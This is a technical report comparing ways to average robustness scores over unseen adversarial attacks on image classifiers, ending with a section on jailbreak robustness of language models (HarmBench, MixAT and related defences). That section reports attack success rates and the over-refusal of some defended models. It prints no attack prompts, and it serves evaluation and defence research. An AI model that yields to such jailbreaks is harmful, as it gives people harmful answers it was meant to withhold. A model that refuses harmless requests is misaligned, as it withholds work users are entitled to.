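Raising the L∞ training strength from ε = 1 to ε = 32 nearly doubles the score against L∞ attacks, from 46.4 to 88.1, but leaves mUAR about the same, at 31.8. mUAR peaks at ε = 4 and then falls, while the L∞ score keeps rising until ε = 16. An evaluator who tested only L∞ attacks would have picked the model trained at ε = 16, whose mUAR of 37.5 is almost five points below the peak. L2 training reaches a higher mUAR, 50.7 at best, and loses little against L∞ attacks.

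Even the L∞-trained models have a UAR below 100 against L∞ attacks. ATA uses the best model's accuracy at each strength, and no single model is best at all six. For example, ATA at the weakest strength is 84.6%, but the model trained at ε = 32 labels only 70.8% of images correctly even before any attack.

Training on L∞ and L2 attacks together raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9. At each step, the researchers attacked every image both ways and trained on whichever version raised the loss more, which doubled the compute.

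Some methods that use no attacks in training raised mUAR with almost no loss of clean accuracy, although from a low starting point. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple image edits, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2, with clean accuracy of 95.1%. Pretraining a larger network, ResNeXt-101, on about a billion images raised its mUAR from 13.4 to 19.0. AugMix's gains varied by attack type. It raised UAR from 24.9 to 38.8 for Elastic and from 15.8 to 28.6 for Fog, but left it at 1.8 for JPEG.

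L2 training leads with or without normalising. Multiplying a type's UAR by its mean ATA (from 59.4% for JPEG to 74.9% for Fog) gives the model's mean accuracy against that type, so the published mUAR puts bounds on the plain average. Even if the L2-trained model's mUAR of 50.7 came mostly from the hardest types and the best L∞-trained model's 42.3 mostly from the easiest, the plain average over all 36 attacks would be at least 31.8% for the L2-trained model and at most 29.9% for the L∞-trained one, assuming no UAR above 100. L2 training also led in the 2023 version of the benchmark, where Kang and colleagues used a plain average over a different set of attacks, but that lead came entirely from JPEG.

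### What CR_ind-avg showed in MultiRobustBench

MultiRobustBench publishes one leaderboard for average performance and another for worst-case performance, both on CIFAR-10. For the average, Dai and colleagues give equal weight to their 180 attacks and to one extra test without an attack, which makes 181 in all. In the 2023 paper, the top three of the 16 models were:

| Training | CR_ind-avg | Clean accuracy (%) | Tests covered in training |
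|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with generated noise, extra data | 67.76 | 88.87 | 16 of 181 |
| L2 attacks, a million synthetic images | 65.44 | 91.79 | 5 of 181 |
| L∞, L2 and L1 attacks with generated noise | 63.54 | 81.45 | 16 of 181 |

The best model therefore reaches, on average, about two thirds of the accuracy of a small network trained on the attack being tested. More than 90% of the tests were not part of the model's training, so this is mostly a score for unseen attacks, although many of them are stronger versions of attacks it has seen.

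Extra data seems to help. The first and third models use the same method, and the version with extra data scores 4.2 points higher. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on LPIPS-bounded attacks with a million synthetic images and reached 69.14, which they call the best result so far. That claim is doubtful because they used weaker Lp attacks in that experiment to save time and, as they acknowledge, its scores aren't directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

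When Dai and colleagues trained four sizes of ResNet on LPIPS-bounded attacks, the two smaller networks generally had higher CR_ind-avg than the two larger ones. The smaller networks also did better after L∞ training and L2 training. Dai and colleagues suggest that larger networks are more likely to overfit to the attacks used in training.

They also report that CR_exp is higher than CR_ind-avg. The gap has an exact expression. If r is a model's share of the reference on each attack, then

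$$\text{CR}_{\text{exp}} - \text{CR}_{\text{ind-avg}} = 100 \times \frac{\text{Cov}(r, \text{acc}^*)}{\text{mean}(\text{acc}^*)}$$

The covariance is positive when a model reaches a larger share of the reference on easy attacks than on hard ones. This is true of Model S in the invented example, whose CR_exp is 8.6 points above its CR_ind-avg. If CR_exp is higher than CR_ind-avg on the leaderboard, then the defences fall further behind specialised models as attacks get harder, a pattern that can be seen only by comparing the two scores.

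Dai and colleagues chose CR_ind-avg for the leaderboard because it compares each accuracy with the best one for the same attack, which they find easier to interpret. They add that CR_exp gives the same top three in the same order. Since CR_exp always ranks models as the plain average does, a plain average over the same 181 tests must also produce that top three. Normalising therefore made no difference to the top three, though it may have changed the order further down, where the paper gives no scores.

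## Where normalised averages go wrong

Dividing by a reference accuracy puts easy and hard attacks on one scale, but each score is then only as reliable as its reference. The worst errors occur when the reference accuracy is very low, no better than guessing, badly estimated or out of date.

### Tiny denominators

At the strongest JPEG setting in the 2019 version of ImageNet-UA, the reference accuracy (ATA) is 1.1%. A model that labels 2.1% of images correctly there scores 191 as a share of the reference, and a model that labels 0.1% correctly scores 9. Both models are useless against the attack. Yet if an evaluator took the mean of the six JPEG ratios, this one strength would put them 30 points apart. Each extra percentage point of accuracy adds

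$$\frac{100}{6 \times 1.1} = 15.2$$

points to that mean. UAR adds up the accuracies before dividing, and the six JPEG references total 356.2, so the same percentage point adds only 100/356.2 = 0.28. Kang and colleagues say their formula makes attacks more comparable "in a stable way", and this is probably what they had in mind.

Small references are also imprecise. The 100-class ImageNet subset has 5,000 validation images, so 1.1% is about 55 of them. If the researchers tested on all 5,000, the standard error is about 0.15 points, or 13% of the reference.

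Adding accuracies before dividing works because each attack's series starts at a strength that barely hurts a trained model, which guarantees some large terms in the total. A benchmark with one strength per attack has no such terms, and its mUAR is a mean of ratios. In that case, the evaluator can set a floor, for example by dividing by 10% whenever the reference accuracy is lower. Any floor is arbitrary, but this one would cut the effect of a percentage point at the strongest JPEG setting from 15.2 to 1.7. Another option is to use only weaker attacks. In the 2019 results for CIFAR-10, the smallest of the 30 ATA values is 17.3%, so a percentage point cannot change any ratio there as much.

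### Credit for guessing

CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a program that answers "cat" for every picture is right 10% of the time. No attack can change that, because the program ignores the picture. Since the reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, the program's normalised score is at least 10 on every attack, and the score rises as harder attacks lower the reference accuracy.

The table compares this program with Laidlaw and colleagues' StAdv-trained model, using the same references as the earlier comparison of PAT-self with Jin and Rinard's defence. All figures are percentages.

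| Attack | Reference accuracy | Always "cat", share of reference | StAdv-trained, share of reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 49.0 | 20.4 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 47.8 | 20.9 | 0.4 |
| StAdv | 53.9 | 18.6 | 100.0 |
| ReColor | 65.0 | 15.4 | 7.8 |
| LPA | 9.8 | 102.0 | at most 11.2 |
| **Mean** | | **35.5** | **at most 23.9** |

The normalised average ranks a program that ignores the picture above a model that withstands warps. The plain average correctly ranks the model higher, at about 12% against 10% for the program.

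Dai and colleagues saw the same effect in training. An untrained network performs at chance, so its accuracy stays at about 10% even under the worst attack in MultiRobustBench. When they trained a network against L∞ attacks, its worst-case score dropped close to zero within 50 epochs, because its predictions now depended on the image and attackers could change them by altering it.

Guessing affects the score less when there are more classes. On the ImageNet subset, guessing gives 1% accuracy. That is a normalised score of 91 at the strongest JPEG setting, but a UAR of only 1.7 for JPEG across all six strengths. The eight networks that Kang and colleagues tested without adversarial training all have a JPEG UAR of 1.8 or 1.9, about the same as guessing.

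The usual correction subtracts the accuracy of guessing, c, from both parts of the ratio:

$$\text{corrected ratio} = 100 \times \frac{\text{acc} - c}{\text{acc}^* - c}$$

Guessing now scores 0 and matching the reference still scores 100. Researchers who train programs to play Atari games use the same formula, with a random player's score as c and a human's score as the reference.

But the correction makes small denominators smaller. At the strongest JPEG setting, the denominator falls from 1.1 to 0.1, so one percentage point of accuracy changes the ratio by 1,000 points. Against LPA, the reference of 9.8% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the denominator is negative and the less accurate model gets the higher score. PAT-self, with 2.1% accuracy, would score 3,950, while Jin and Rinard's defence, with 9.1%, would score 450. Strictly, acc* can't be below 10%, because the "cat" program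 is a possible model. But setting the reference to 10% makes the denominator zero and the ratio undefined, so a corrected average has to leave out any attack that no model withstands better than chance.

Attacks also routinely push accuracy below chance, since they steer a model towards wrong answers. Of the 20 CIFAR-10 accuracies in the first table of this report (five models against four attacks), 12 are below 10%, so correcting for chance would make them negative. Replacing negative scores with zero would hide the difference between 0% and 9%. The correction is safest on totals. For JPEG, it changes UAR's denominator only from 356.2 to 350.2.

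### Rankings that depend on the reference

Suppose two models face two attacks, and researchers then revise the second attack's reference from 20% to 8%, perhaps because a better search shows that the reference model was weaker than they thought. (Assume the better search doesn't change the two models' own accuracies.)

| | Accuracy, attack 1 | Accuracy, attack 2 | Mean ratio, references 60 and 20 | Mean ratio, references 60 and 8 |
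|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model T | 60 | 4 | 60.0 | 75.0 |
| Model U | 50 | 6 | 56.7 | 79.2 |

Neither model has changed, but U overtakes T. T leads whenever the second reference is above 12%, and U leads whenever it is below.

The choice of reference accuracies also affects published comparisons. In the CIFAR-10 results, PAT-self competes with the defence described in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks* (Jin and Rinard, 2020). With LPA excluded, PAT-self leads by 82.5 to 78.9 on the mean of ratios. Using the higher reference accuracies from models trained at double strength (76.1% for StAdv and 81.2% for ReColor) reduces the lead from 3.6 points to 0.5.

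Small details of training can also change the references. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares two common setups that differ in the penalty on large parameters, the attack's random starting point and how one type of layer behaves while the attack runs. On CIFAR-10, these differences can change robust accuracy by 5%. The ranking stays the same if every reference is off by the same proportion, but it can change if some are further off than others.

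Computer engineers had this argument in the 1980s, when they compared machines by dividing each program's running time by the time on a reference machine. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How Not to Lie with Statistics*, pointed out that the arithmetic mean of such ratios can rank machines differently depending on which machine is the reference. They recommended the geometric mean, which multiplies n ratios together and takes the nth root:

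$$\left(\prod_{A} \frac{\text{acc}(h, A)}{\text{acc}^*(A)}\right)^{1/n} = \frac{\left(\prod_{A} \text{acc}(h, A)\right)^{1/n}}{\left(\prod_{A} \text{acc}^*(A)\right)^{1/n}}$$

The denominator on the right is the same for every model, so the references can't affect the order. Model U leads 50.0 to 44.7 with references of 60% and 20%, and 79.1 to 70.7 with references of 60% and 8%.

James Smith replied in *Characterizing Computer Performance with a Single Number* (1988) that a consistent ranking can still be wrong. Computer users care about the total time their programs take, which the geometric mean doesn't track. Smith advised adding up the times first and normalising afterwards, if at all. UAR and CR_exp follow that order. The objection also applies to robust accuracy, because T labels more images correctly than U (32% against 28% on average) but ranks below U on the geometric mean.

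The geometric mean is also zero whenever any accuracy is zero, and zero accuracies are common in this field. The ReColor-trained CIFAR-10 model scores 8.5%, 3.9%, 0.0% and 65.0% against L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor, so its geometric mean is 0. If its StAdv accuracy were 0.1%, its geometric mean would be 3.8%, well above the StAdv-trained model's 1.5%, while its plain average would rise by only 0.025 points. Adding a small constant to every accuracy keeps the geometric mean above zero, but the size of the constant then affects the ranking.

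Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) warned in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that a few Atari games with enormous normalised scores can dominate the mean. They proposed dropping the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averaging the rest. That suits a noisy set of games better than a test of unseen attacks, where the bottom quarter contains the failures the test is meant to find.

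### Scores above 100 and references that age

A score above 100 means the model beat the reference, so the reference was not the best achievable accuracy. Results on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, suggest how far above 100 scores could go. Its most robust CIFAR-10 model has 73.71% accuracy under L∞ attacks of 8/255. The next table divides that figure by the accuracy of each of three 18-layer networks on the same leaderboard, because MultiRobustBench takes its references from networks of about that size.

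| How the 18-layer network was trained | Accuracy (%) | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast adversarial training | 43.21 | 171 |
| Adversarial training with improved data augmentation | 52.48 | 140 |
| Adversarial training with 100 million synthetic images | 58.50 | 126 |

In an average, a score above 100 on one attack can hide a low score on another. A model that scores 140 against L∞ attacks and 60 against warps averages 100, which looks like parity with specialised defences. Capping each score at 100 prevents this, but the average then ignores any real progress beyond the reference. It seems better to leave the scores uncapped and report each one above 100, because such a score also shows that its reference needs replacing.

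A reference becomes outdated as defences improve. The only 2018 entry on RobustBench, the model of Mądry and colleagues, scores 44.04%. The best entry from 2021 scores 66.56%, and the best from 2024 scores 73.71%. If the reference were always the best model listed so far, the 2018 model's normalised score would have fallen from 100 to 66 and then to 60, even though the model had not changed.

Progress is also uneven, because researchers have worked on L∞ attacks far more than on warps. An evaluator who keeps every reference current would therefore raise the L∞ reference most, which reduces the weight of L∞ accuracy in the mean of ratios. The ranking of old models could then change without anyone retesting them. Fixed references, which Kang and colleagues recommend, keep scores comparable over time, but a score of 100 gradually stops meaning "as good as possible". Benchmark maintainers can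 manage this by versioning each set of references and publishing the raw accuracies, so anyone can recalculate old scores.

### Extra weight on the least certain results

Normalising magnifies errors in measured accuracy as well as real differences. Suppose a weak search overstates a model's accuracy against one of five attacks by two points, but the reference accuracy for that attack is correct. The plain average is then 0.4 points too high. The mean of ratios is 0.8 points too high if the reference is 50%, and 4 points too high if it is 10%.

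Dividing by a small reference accuracy also magnifies sampling error. With 10,000 test images, the ratio has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points for a model that matches a reference accuracy of 80%, and about 3 points for one that matches a reference accuracy of 10%. These figures don't include error in the reference itself.

Errors from weak searches can be much larger, as they were for Jin and Rinard's method, which penalises a network for responding differently to two opposite random perturbations of each training image. The first version of their paper reported 71.22% accuracy against L∞ attacks of 8/255. In *AutoAttack*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested the released model with their package of stronger searches and measured 1.35%, which RobustBench still lists. With a reference of 49.0%, this correction lowers the ratio from 145 to 3.

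Laidlaw and colleagues and MultiRobustBench tested a later model. In the revised paper, Jin and Rinard report 40.54% accuracy under PGD and 36.90% under AutoAttack+, a slower version of AutoAttack with more restarts. Laidlaw and colleagues measured nearly the same, 36.8%. The models also differ in clean accuracy, which was 90.84% for the first model but is 69.95% for the later one in the revised paper and 72.14% in MultiRobustBench. Later tests therefore refuted the original result, while stronger attacks lowered the revised one by only 3.6 points.

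Those tests don't establish the model's accuracy against LPA, because AutoAttack covers only L∞, L2 and L1 attacks. Jin and Rinard's defence leads PAT-self on the normalised average because of its 9.1% accuracy against LPA. If a better search cut that by 5.6 points, to 3.5%, and nothing else changed, the lead would disappear. AutoAttack+ lowered the L∞ result by almost as much. There is no direct evidence that LPA overstates the defence's accuracy, but the 11-point lead is somewhat suspect because it depends on one low accuracy.

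Evaluators can reduce these errors by running several searches and keeping the lowest accuracy, as RobustBench does for its "best known" figure. For one defence, accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent search. Dai and colleagues limit MultiRobustBench to models with usable gradients and no randomness in their output, because their attacks may give inaccurate results on other models.

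Verification gives a lower bound on a model's accuracy under attack by proving that no permitted change to a given image will fool the model. Jin and Rinard verified a small network on 21.04% of images, and it withstood PGD on 25.56%, so its true accuracy under attack lies between the two. But the method is slow, and this network labelled only 36.66% of unattacked images correctly.

### Alternatives to dividing

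Subtracting avoids small denominators altogether. The shortfall on an attack is acc* − acc, and its mean over all attacks is the mean reference minus the plain average. It therefore ranks models exactly as the plain average does, unless the evaluator counts surpluses as zero:

$$\text{capped shortfall}(h) = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{A \in K} \max\left(0,\ \text{acc}^*(A) - \text{acc}(h, A)\right)$$

A surplus on one attack then can't offset a failure on another. Agarwal and colleagues use a similar measure for games, which they call the optimality gap. An attack with a reference accuracy of 10% can add at most 10 points to the sum, so hard attacks have little influence, as in the plain average.

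Dai and colleagues define a good defence using a ratio of error rates instead of accuracies, which makes the denominator small for easy attacks rather than hard ones. If the reference model gets 5% of images wrong, each further percentage point of error in the defended model adds 0.2 to the ratio.

Averaging each model's rank across attacks requires no references, but it ignores the size of the differences in accuracy. Among the five CIFAR-10 models in the first table, the L∞-trained and L2-trained models tie with an average rank of 2, although their average accuracies are 31.9% and 37.2%. The L2-trained model is 28.6 points more accurate against L2 attacks, and the L∞-trained model is 1.0 point more accurate against recolouring, but each lead counts as one place in the ranking.

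Average ranks also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Suppose model V beats model W on two attacks and loses to it on a third. V's average rank is 1.33 and W's is 1.67. If two more models are added that are worse than both on the first two attacks and fall between them on the third, V's average rank worsens to 2.00 while W's stays at 1.67, which is now the best.

Whether PAT-self or Jin and Rinard's defence scores better depends on the method. The table uses the same five attacks and references as before, and a lower shortfall is better.

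| Summary | PAT-self | Jin and Rinard | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (%) | 36.9 | 36.2 | PAT-self |
| Mean of ratios | 70.3 | 81.7 | Jin and Rinard |
| Geometric mean of accuracies (%) | 23.6 | 30.4 | Jin and Rinard |
| Mean shortfall (points) | 8.2 | 8.9 | PAT-self |
| Mean capped shortfall (points) | 9.4 | 8.9 | Jin and Rinard |
| Attacks on which the model is more accurate | 2 | 3 | Jin and Rinard |

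The capped shortfall favours Jin and Rinard's defence for a different reason from the mean of ratios. PAT-self beats the recolouring reference by 6 points, but the cap stops that lead from counting. Together, the six summaries are not strong evidence for either model, because they all use the same ten accuracies.

Evaluators can also choose attack strengths with nearly equal references, so that there is little left to correct. The 2019 CIFAR-10 results of Kang and colleagues allow a close match at around 70%:

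| Attack | Strength | Reference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 8 | 71.3 |
| L2 | 320 | 67.3 |
| L1 | 1,560 | 73.8 |
| JPEG | 0.5 | 69.7 |
| Elastic | 0.5 | 72.1 |

With these strengths, dividing by the reference would give a point of accuracy against L2 only 1.10 times the weight of a point against L1. A plain average would do almost as well, and readers could still interpret it as a share of images. Matching at a harder level, around 47%, would need a finer series for JPEG, whose reference drops from 69.7% to 35.4% in one doubling. Matched strengths still need good reference estimates, but an error of a few points no longer matters much because no reference is close to zero.

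### Why ImageNet-UA stopped normalising

In 2023, ImageNet-UA switched from mUAR to the unnormalised UA2. The 2023 paper by Kang and colleagues does not explain the change or mention UAR or ATA.

The amount of computation may have been one reason. The 2019 version used 48 reference models, six for each of eight attacks, trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The 2023 version has nineteen attacks and uses all 1,000 classes. Six reference models for every attack would mean training 114, each on about ten times as many images, which would take roughly 24 times the computation.

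The models had also changed, and the 2023 comparison includes large pretrained networks such as DINOv2, which has 86.1% clean accuracy, compared with 76.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Reference accuracies from adversarially trained ResNet-50s would give little indication of what such networks could achieve. Because the 2023 paper defines unforeseen robustness as expected accuracy under a random attack, a plain average, unlike a mean of ratios, estimates it directly.

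Dai and colleagues made a similar move when they reported a plain average in their 2025 paper, despite having objected to it in MultiRobustBench.

DINOv2 has a UA2 of 27.7%, but without references it is hard to tell how good that is. Kang and colleagues compare it with people, who labelled 91.2% of the attacked images correctly, and conclude that models have plenty of room to improve. Human accuracy could also serve as the denominator. It ranges from 80.2% for Glitch to 93.4% for JPEG and Gabor, so it never comes near zero, and measuring it requires no adversarial training. Dividing each result by it raises DINOv2 from 27.7 to 30.4 and the L∞-trained ViT-base from 25.8 to 28.3, so their order doesn't change and the gap stays at about two points.

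However, human accuracy shows that the pictures are still recognisable, but unlike a trained reference, it doesn't show how much of the remaining gap any known defence could close. The raters chose from a list of labels on a 200-class subset, and the attacks searched for changes that fool networks, not people.

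## Reporting the average beside worst-case results

Average accuracy over a set of attacks measures robustness to an attacker who picks one of them at random. Laidlaw and colleagues' L2-trained CIFAR-10 model averages 37.2% accuracy over L∞, L2, StAdv and ReColor attacks, but only 7.8% against an attacker who always uses StAdv. Someone who saw only the average couldn't tell this model from one that scores 37.2% against all four. Dividing by reference accuracies doesn't help, because an average of the normalised scores can still hide a low score on one attack.

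*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker searches for it deliberately.

### Three worst-case measures

Accuracy under the single worst attack is the lowest accuracy in the table, whereas union accuracy counts only the images that survive every attack. For a set 𝒜 of attacks and n images,

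$$\text{worst attack}(h) = \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(A), \qquad \text{union}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} c_i(A)$$

where c_i(A) is 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack A and 0 if it doesn't. An attacker who must use the same attack on every image can push accuracy down to the first figure. An attacker who can choose again for each image can push it down to the second.

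The competitiveness ratio has a worst-case version too, which Dai and colleagues use for the second MultiRobustBench leaderboard. CR_ind-avg is the mean of a model's shares of the reference accuracies, and CR_ind-worst is the smallest share:

$$\text{CR}_{\text{ind-worst}}(h) = 100 \times \min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} \frac{\text{acc}(h, A)}{\text{acc}^*(A)}$$

The table compares three invented models on ten images. The reference accuracy is 80% against a warp and 30% against a recolouring attack.

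| Model | Images correct under the warp | Images correct under recolouring | Plain average (%) | Worst attack (%) | Union (%) | CR_ind-worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 to 4 | 4 to 6 | 35 | **30** | 10 | 50 |
| Y | 1 to 8 | 9 and 10 | **50** | 20 | 0 | **67** |
| Z | 1 to 3 | 1 and 2 | 25 | 20 | **20** | 38 |

A different model ranks first on each worst-case measure. Model Y has the best average, but it misclassifies every image when an attacker can pick between the two attacks for each one. Model Z has the lowest average and the highest union accuracy, because whenever it classifies a recoloured image correctly, it also classifies the warped version correctly.

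CR_ind-worst is the lowest share of the possible accuracy that a model reaches on any attack. It isn't itself an accuracy, and no attacker is trying to minimise it. Model X gets more images right under the warp than under recolouring, yet its lowest share comes from the warp, where it reaches only half of the possible accuracy. CR_ind-worst can help a developer decide what to fix next, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how often attackers will succeed.

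Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each input against all the attacks, as union accuracy does. They say the result is often close to the accuracy under the worst single attack but is always at least as informative. It also gives a way to rank two defences when one does better against attack 1 and the other against attack 2.

They add the condition that both defences must be meant to withstand the same permitted changes. Their advice therefore applies most directly to several searches for the same type of attack, where the lowest result for each image is the best estimate. A union over L2 attacks and warps also assumes that the attacker may use either. This makes it a fair test of a defence claimed to withstand unseen attacks in general, but not of one claimed to withstand only L2 attacks.

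### High averages and very low minimums

On MultiRobustBench, the best CR_ind-avg is 67.76 and the best CR_ind-worst is 3.30. The three models that lead the worst-case leaderboard rank fourth, fifth and sixth on the average:

| Training | CR_ind-worst | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS-bounded attacks, with a penalty when two attacked versions of an image get different outputs | 3.30 | 72.47 |
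| LPIPS-bounded attacks (Laidlaw and colleagues) | 3.04 | 71.58 |
| Random perturbations (Jin and Rinard) | 2.47 | 72.14 |

These models also have the lowest clean accuracy of the 16, so Dai and colleagues suspect a trade-off between clean accuracy and worst-case robustness.

In a later position paper, Dai and colleagues describe the top result as 3.3% robustness, but 3.30 is a percentage of the reference accuracy. If the reference for that attack was 40%, the model classified 1.3% of images correctly. And if the same attack was the worst for the third-placed model, the two models differed by 33 correctly classified images out of 10,000.

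The order of the three also depends on how the worst-case score is calculated. Dai and colleagues also tried dividing a model's lowest accuracy by the lowest reference accuracy, even when the two came from different attacks. The same three models led, but in reverse order.

The scores are low partly because MultiRobustBench tests a wide range of attacks. Adding tests can lower a minimum but never raise it, and the benchmark includes L2 attacks of up to 2.5, five times the usual training strength. Dividing by the reference partly corrects for this. Even so, every defence on the leaderboard has at least one test on which it does worse than guessing, which scores at least 10.

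A change can improve the average without improving the minimum. When Dai and colleagues added synthetic images to perceptual training, CR_ind-avg rose to 69.14, but CR_ind-worst stayed about the same. They found that the extra images improved the worst result for six of the nine attack types: L1, L2, L∞, both JPEG attacks and the LPIPS-bounded attacks. The worst results for StAdv and ReColor got much worse. The worst results for Elastic, which largely determined the overall minimum, didn't improve.

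The effect on the minimum also depended on the attack used in training. Extra data made no significant difference to CR_ind-worst after L∞ training, lowered it after L2 training, and raised it after training on L1, L2 and L∞ attacks together. The average rose in every case, so someone who saw only averages would conclude that more data always helps.

Adding the troublesome attack to the training set doesn't necessarily fix the problem either. Because the worst result against Elastic fell during perceptual training, Dai and colleagues trained another model on both Elastic and LPIPS-bounded attacks, but the training curves looked much the same.

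### Should one near-impossible attack decide the score?

Dai and colleagues object that union accuracy, like the plain average, ignores how hard each attack is. If one attack reduces every model to guessing among ten classes, union accuracy can't exceed about 10%, however well a defence handles the other attacks. CR_ind-worst removes this ceiling because a model that matches the 10% reference scores 100 for that attack.

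The ceiling on accuracy still matters to someone deciding whether to deploy the model, though. Attackers who are free to use that attack will use it, and the model will be wrong about nine times in ten, even though a CR_ind-worst of 100 would make it look perfect. Dai and colleagues point out in the position paper that an attacker can easily get past a defence by switching to a type of attack it doesn't cover.

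The objection is stronger when the purpose is to compare defences. If two models have union accuracies of 9% and 8% because one attack is nearly impossible to defend against, those scores may hide a large difference between the models on all the other attacks. An evaluator can publish union accuracy both with and without that attack. Leaving it out altogether needs a reason related to attackers, for example that the altered images no longer show the original object, or that the attack requires access that outsiders won't have. Difficulty alone isn't a good reason, because it makes the attack attractive to attackers.

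The references in CR_ind-worst come from different models, each trained on one attack, and a single model may be unable to match them all. Tramèr and Boneh's toy problem, where no model withstands both attacks, is an extreme case. Even the best possible defence may therefore score below 100. A fairer reference for a worst-case score would be the best union accuracy that any one model has achieved on the same set of attacks.

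### The stability constant

A defence may do well against the attacks it trained on and then fail suddenly against others that are no harder. Dai and colleagues measure this with the stability constant:

$$L_\alpha(h) = \max_{\substack{A_1 \in K_{\text{known}},\ A_2 \in K \\ 0 < |d(A_1) - d(A_2)| \le \alpha}} \frac{|\text{acc}(h, A_1) - \text{acc}(h, A_2)|}{|d(A_1) - d(A_2)|}$$

Here K_known contains the attacks the defender knew about, K contains all the test attacks, and d(A) is an attack's difficulty, 1 − acc*. MultiRobustBench compares only attacks whose difficulties are within α = 3 percentage points of each other. For example, if a model has 68% accuracy against a known attack with a difficulty of 30%, and 28% accuracy against an unseen attack with a difficulty of 32%, the ratio of the accuracy gap to the difficulty gap is 40/2 = 20. The constant is the largest such ratio, and lower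 is better.

The published constants range from 1.75 to 5,823. Values in the thousands arise when two attacks are almost equally difficult. For example, a 20-point drop in accuracy between attacks whose difficulties differ by 0.01 points gives a ratio of 2,000. But nobody knows the difficulties that precisely, since sampling error alone is about half a point for an accuracy near 50%. The large constants are therefore probably due in good part to chance. When Dai and colleagues narrowed α from 3 points to 1, the constant changed for only one model, as one would expect if near-ties in difficulty produce the extreme ratios.

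The constants can also be compared only between models trained on the same attacks. Jin and Rinard's defence has the lowest constant, 1.75, but it was trained without attacks, so the formula compares the test attacks only with clean images. Among the four L2-trained models, the constant ranges from 457.71 for the model trained with a million synthetic images to 1,110 for standard adversarial training. Reporting the largest drop in percentage points, without dividing by the difference in difficulty, would be more stable and easier to understand.

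### When an average is the right target

An average is the right summary when nobody chooses the attack to suit the model. Rain, blur and camera noise occur regardless of a classifier's weaknesses, and some human attackers use one published tool on every target.

Most systems probably face a mixture of attackers. If a share p of them can try every attack on each image and the rest use one at random, then

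$$\text{expected accuracy} = (1 - p) \times \text{average} + p \times \text{union}$$

In the invented example, Model Y has an average accuracy of 50% and a union accuracy of 0%, compared with 25% and 20% for Model Z. Y is better if fewer than 56% of attackers can choose freely. If evaluators publish both figures, readers can apply their own estimate of p.

Averages are also better for tracking progress while worst-case results are close to zero. Every CR_ind-worst on the leaderboard is 3.30 or below. If a model improved greatly against eight attack types but the ninth still defeated it, its average would rise while its worst-case score stayed the same.

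### Averages over attacks on language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which the attack gets a harmful answer. Subtracting this rate from 100% gives the counterpart of robust accuracy. A program called a judge, often another language model, classifies each answer as harmful or not, because answers can't be checked against a key the way an image classifier's labels can.

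*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, and ranked both attacks and models by average success rate without dividing by a reference. None of the attacks worked on every model, but every model was vulnerable to at least one. Developers may not tune on HarmBench's 410 test requests, but they do have access to the attacks. Its averages therefore measure robustness to unseen requests, and only partly to unseen attacks.

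Reporting both the average and the worst case matters for R2D2, an adversarial training method from the same paper that trains on one automated attack. That attack succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. R2D2 had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models, but it helped less against attacks unlike the one used in training. Image classifiers show a similar pattern.

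*MixAT* (2025) introduces a defence that trains on rephrased requests and on small changes to the numbers that represent their words inside the model. The paper also reports a worst-case result, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded (100% minus union accuracy). The table shows results, in percentages, for versions of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on seven tests: a plain harmful request and six kinds of attack. The means and the highest single rates are calculated from the published results. CAT trains only on changes to the internal word representations, and LAT trains on changes to the model's hidden layers.

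| Defence | Mean success | Highest success on one test | At least one success | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| R2D2 | 21.1 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
| CAT, released model | 20.0 | 42.5 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| CAT, retrained | 17.1 | 55.0 | 67.5 | 50.0 |
| LAT, fine-tuned version | 18.6 | 30.0 | 52.5 | 38.4 |
| MixAT | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 74.0 |

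The released CAT model looks fairly safe on average, with attacks succeeding 20% of the time, but an attacker who can try all seven attacks gets a harmful answer to 70% of requests. The worst single result is 42.5%, so it isn't a good substitute for the combined 70% figure here, although Carlini and colleagues found that the two measures are often close in work on a single kind of attack.

The mean and the union also rank defences differently. The retrained CAT model does better than LAT on the mean, 17.1% to 18.6%, but worse by 15 points on the union. This is weak evidence, since the tests use 40 requests and a 15-point gap is only six of them. MixAT is clearly the best on both measures, though MixAT and R2D2 were each trained with one of the attacks.

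The last column matters as much as the others, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. LAT has a low union figure but heavily damages the model, which answers only 38.4% of harmless requests and scores 22.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.2% for the undefended model.

### What could serve as a reference

Neither HarmBench's ranking nor *MixAT*'s main comparison adjusts for difficulty. The obvious adjustment, as in the image benchmarks, would be to divide each model's refusal rate (100% minus the success rate) by the best refusal rate that any defence achieves against the same attack. This would not change the Zephyr-7B results, because in each of the seven tests at least one of the paper's ten versions of the model refused every request, so every divisor would be 100%.

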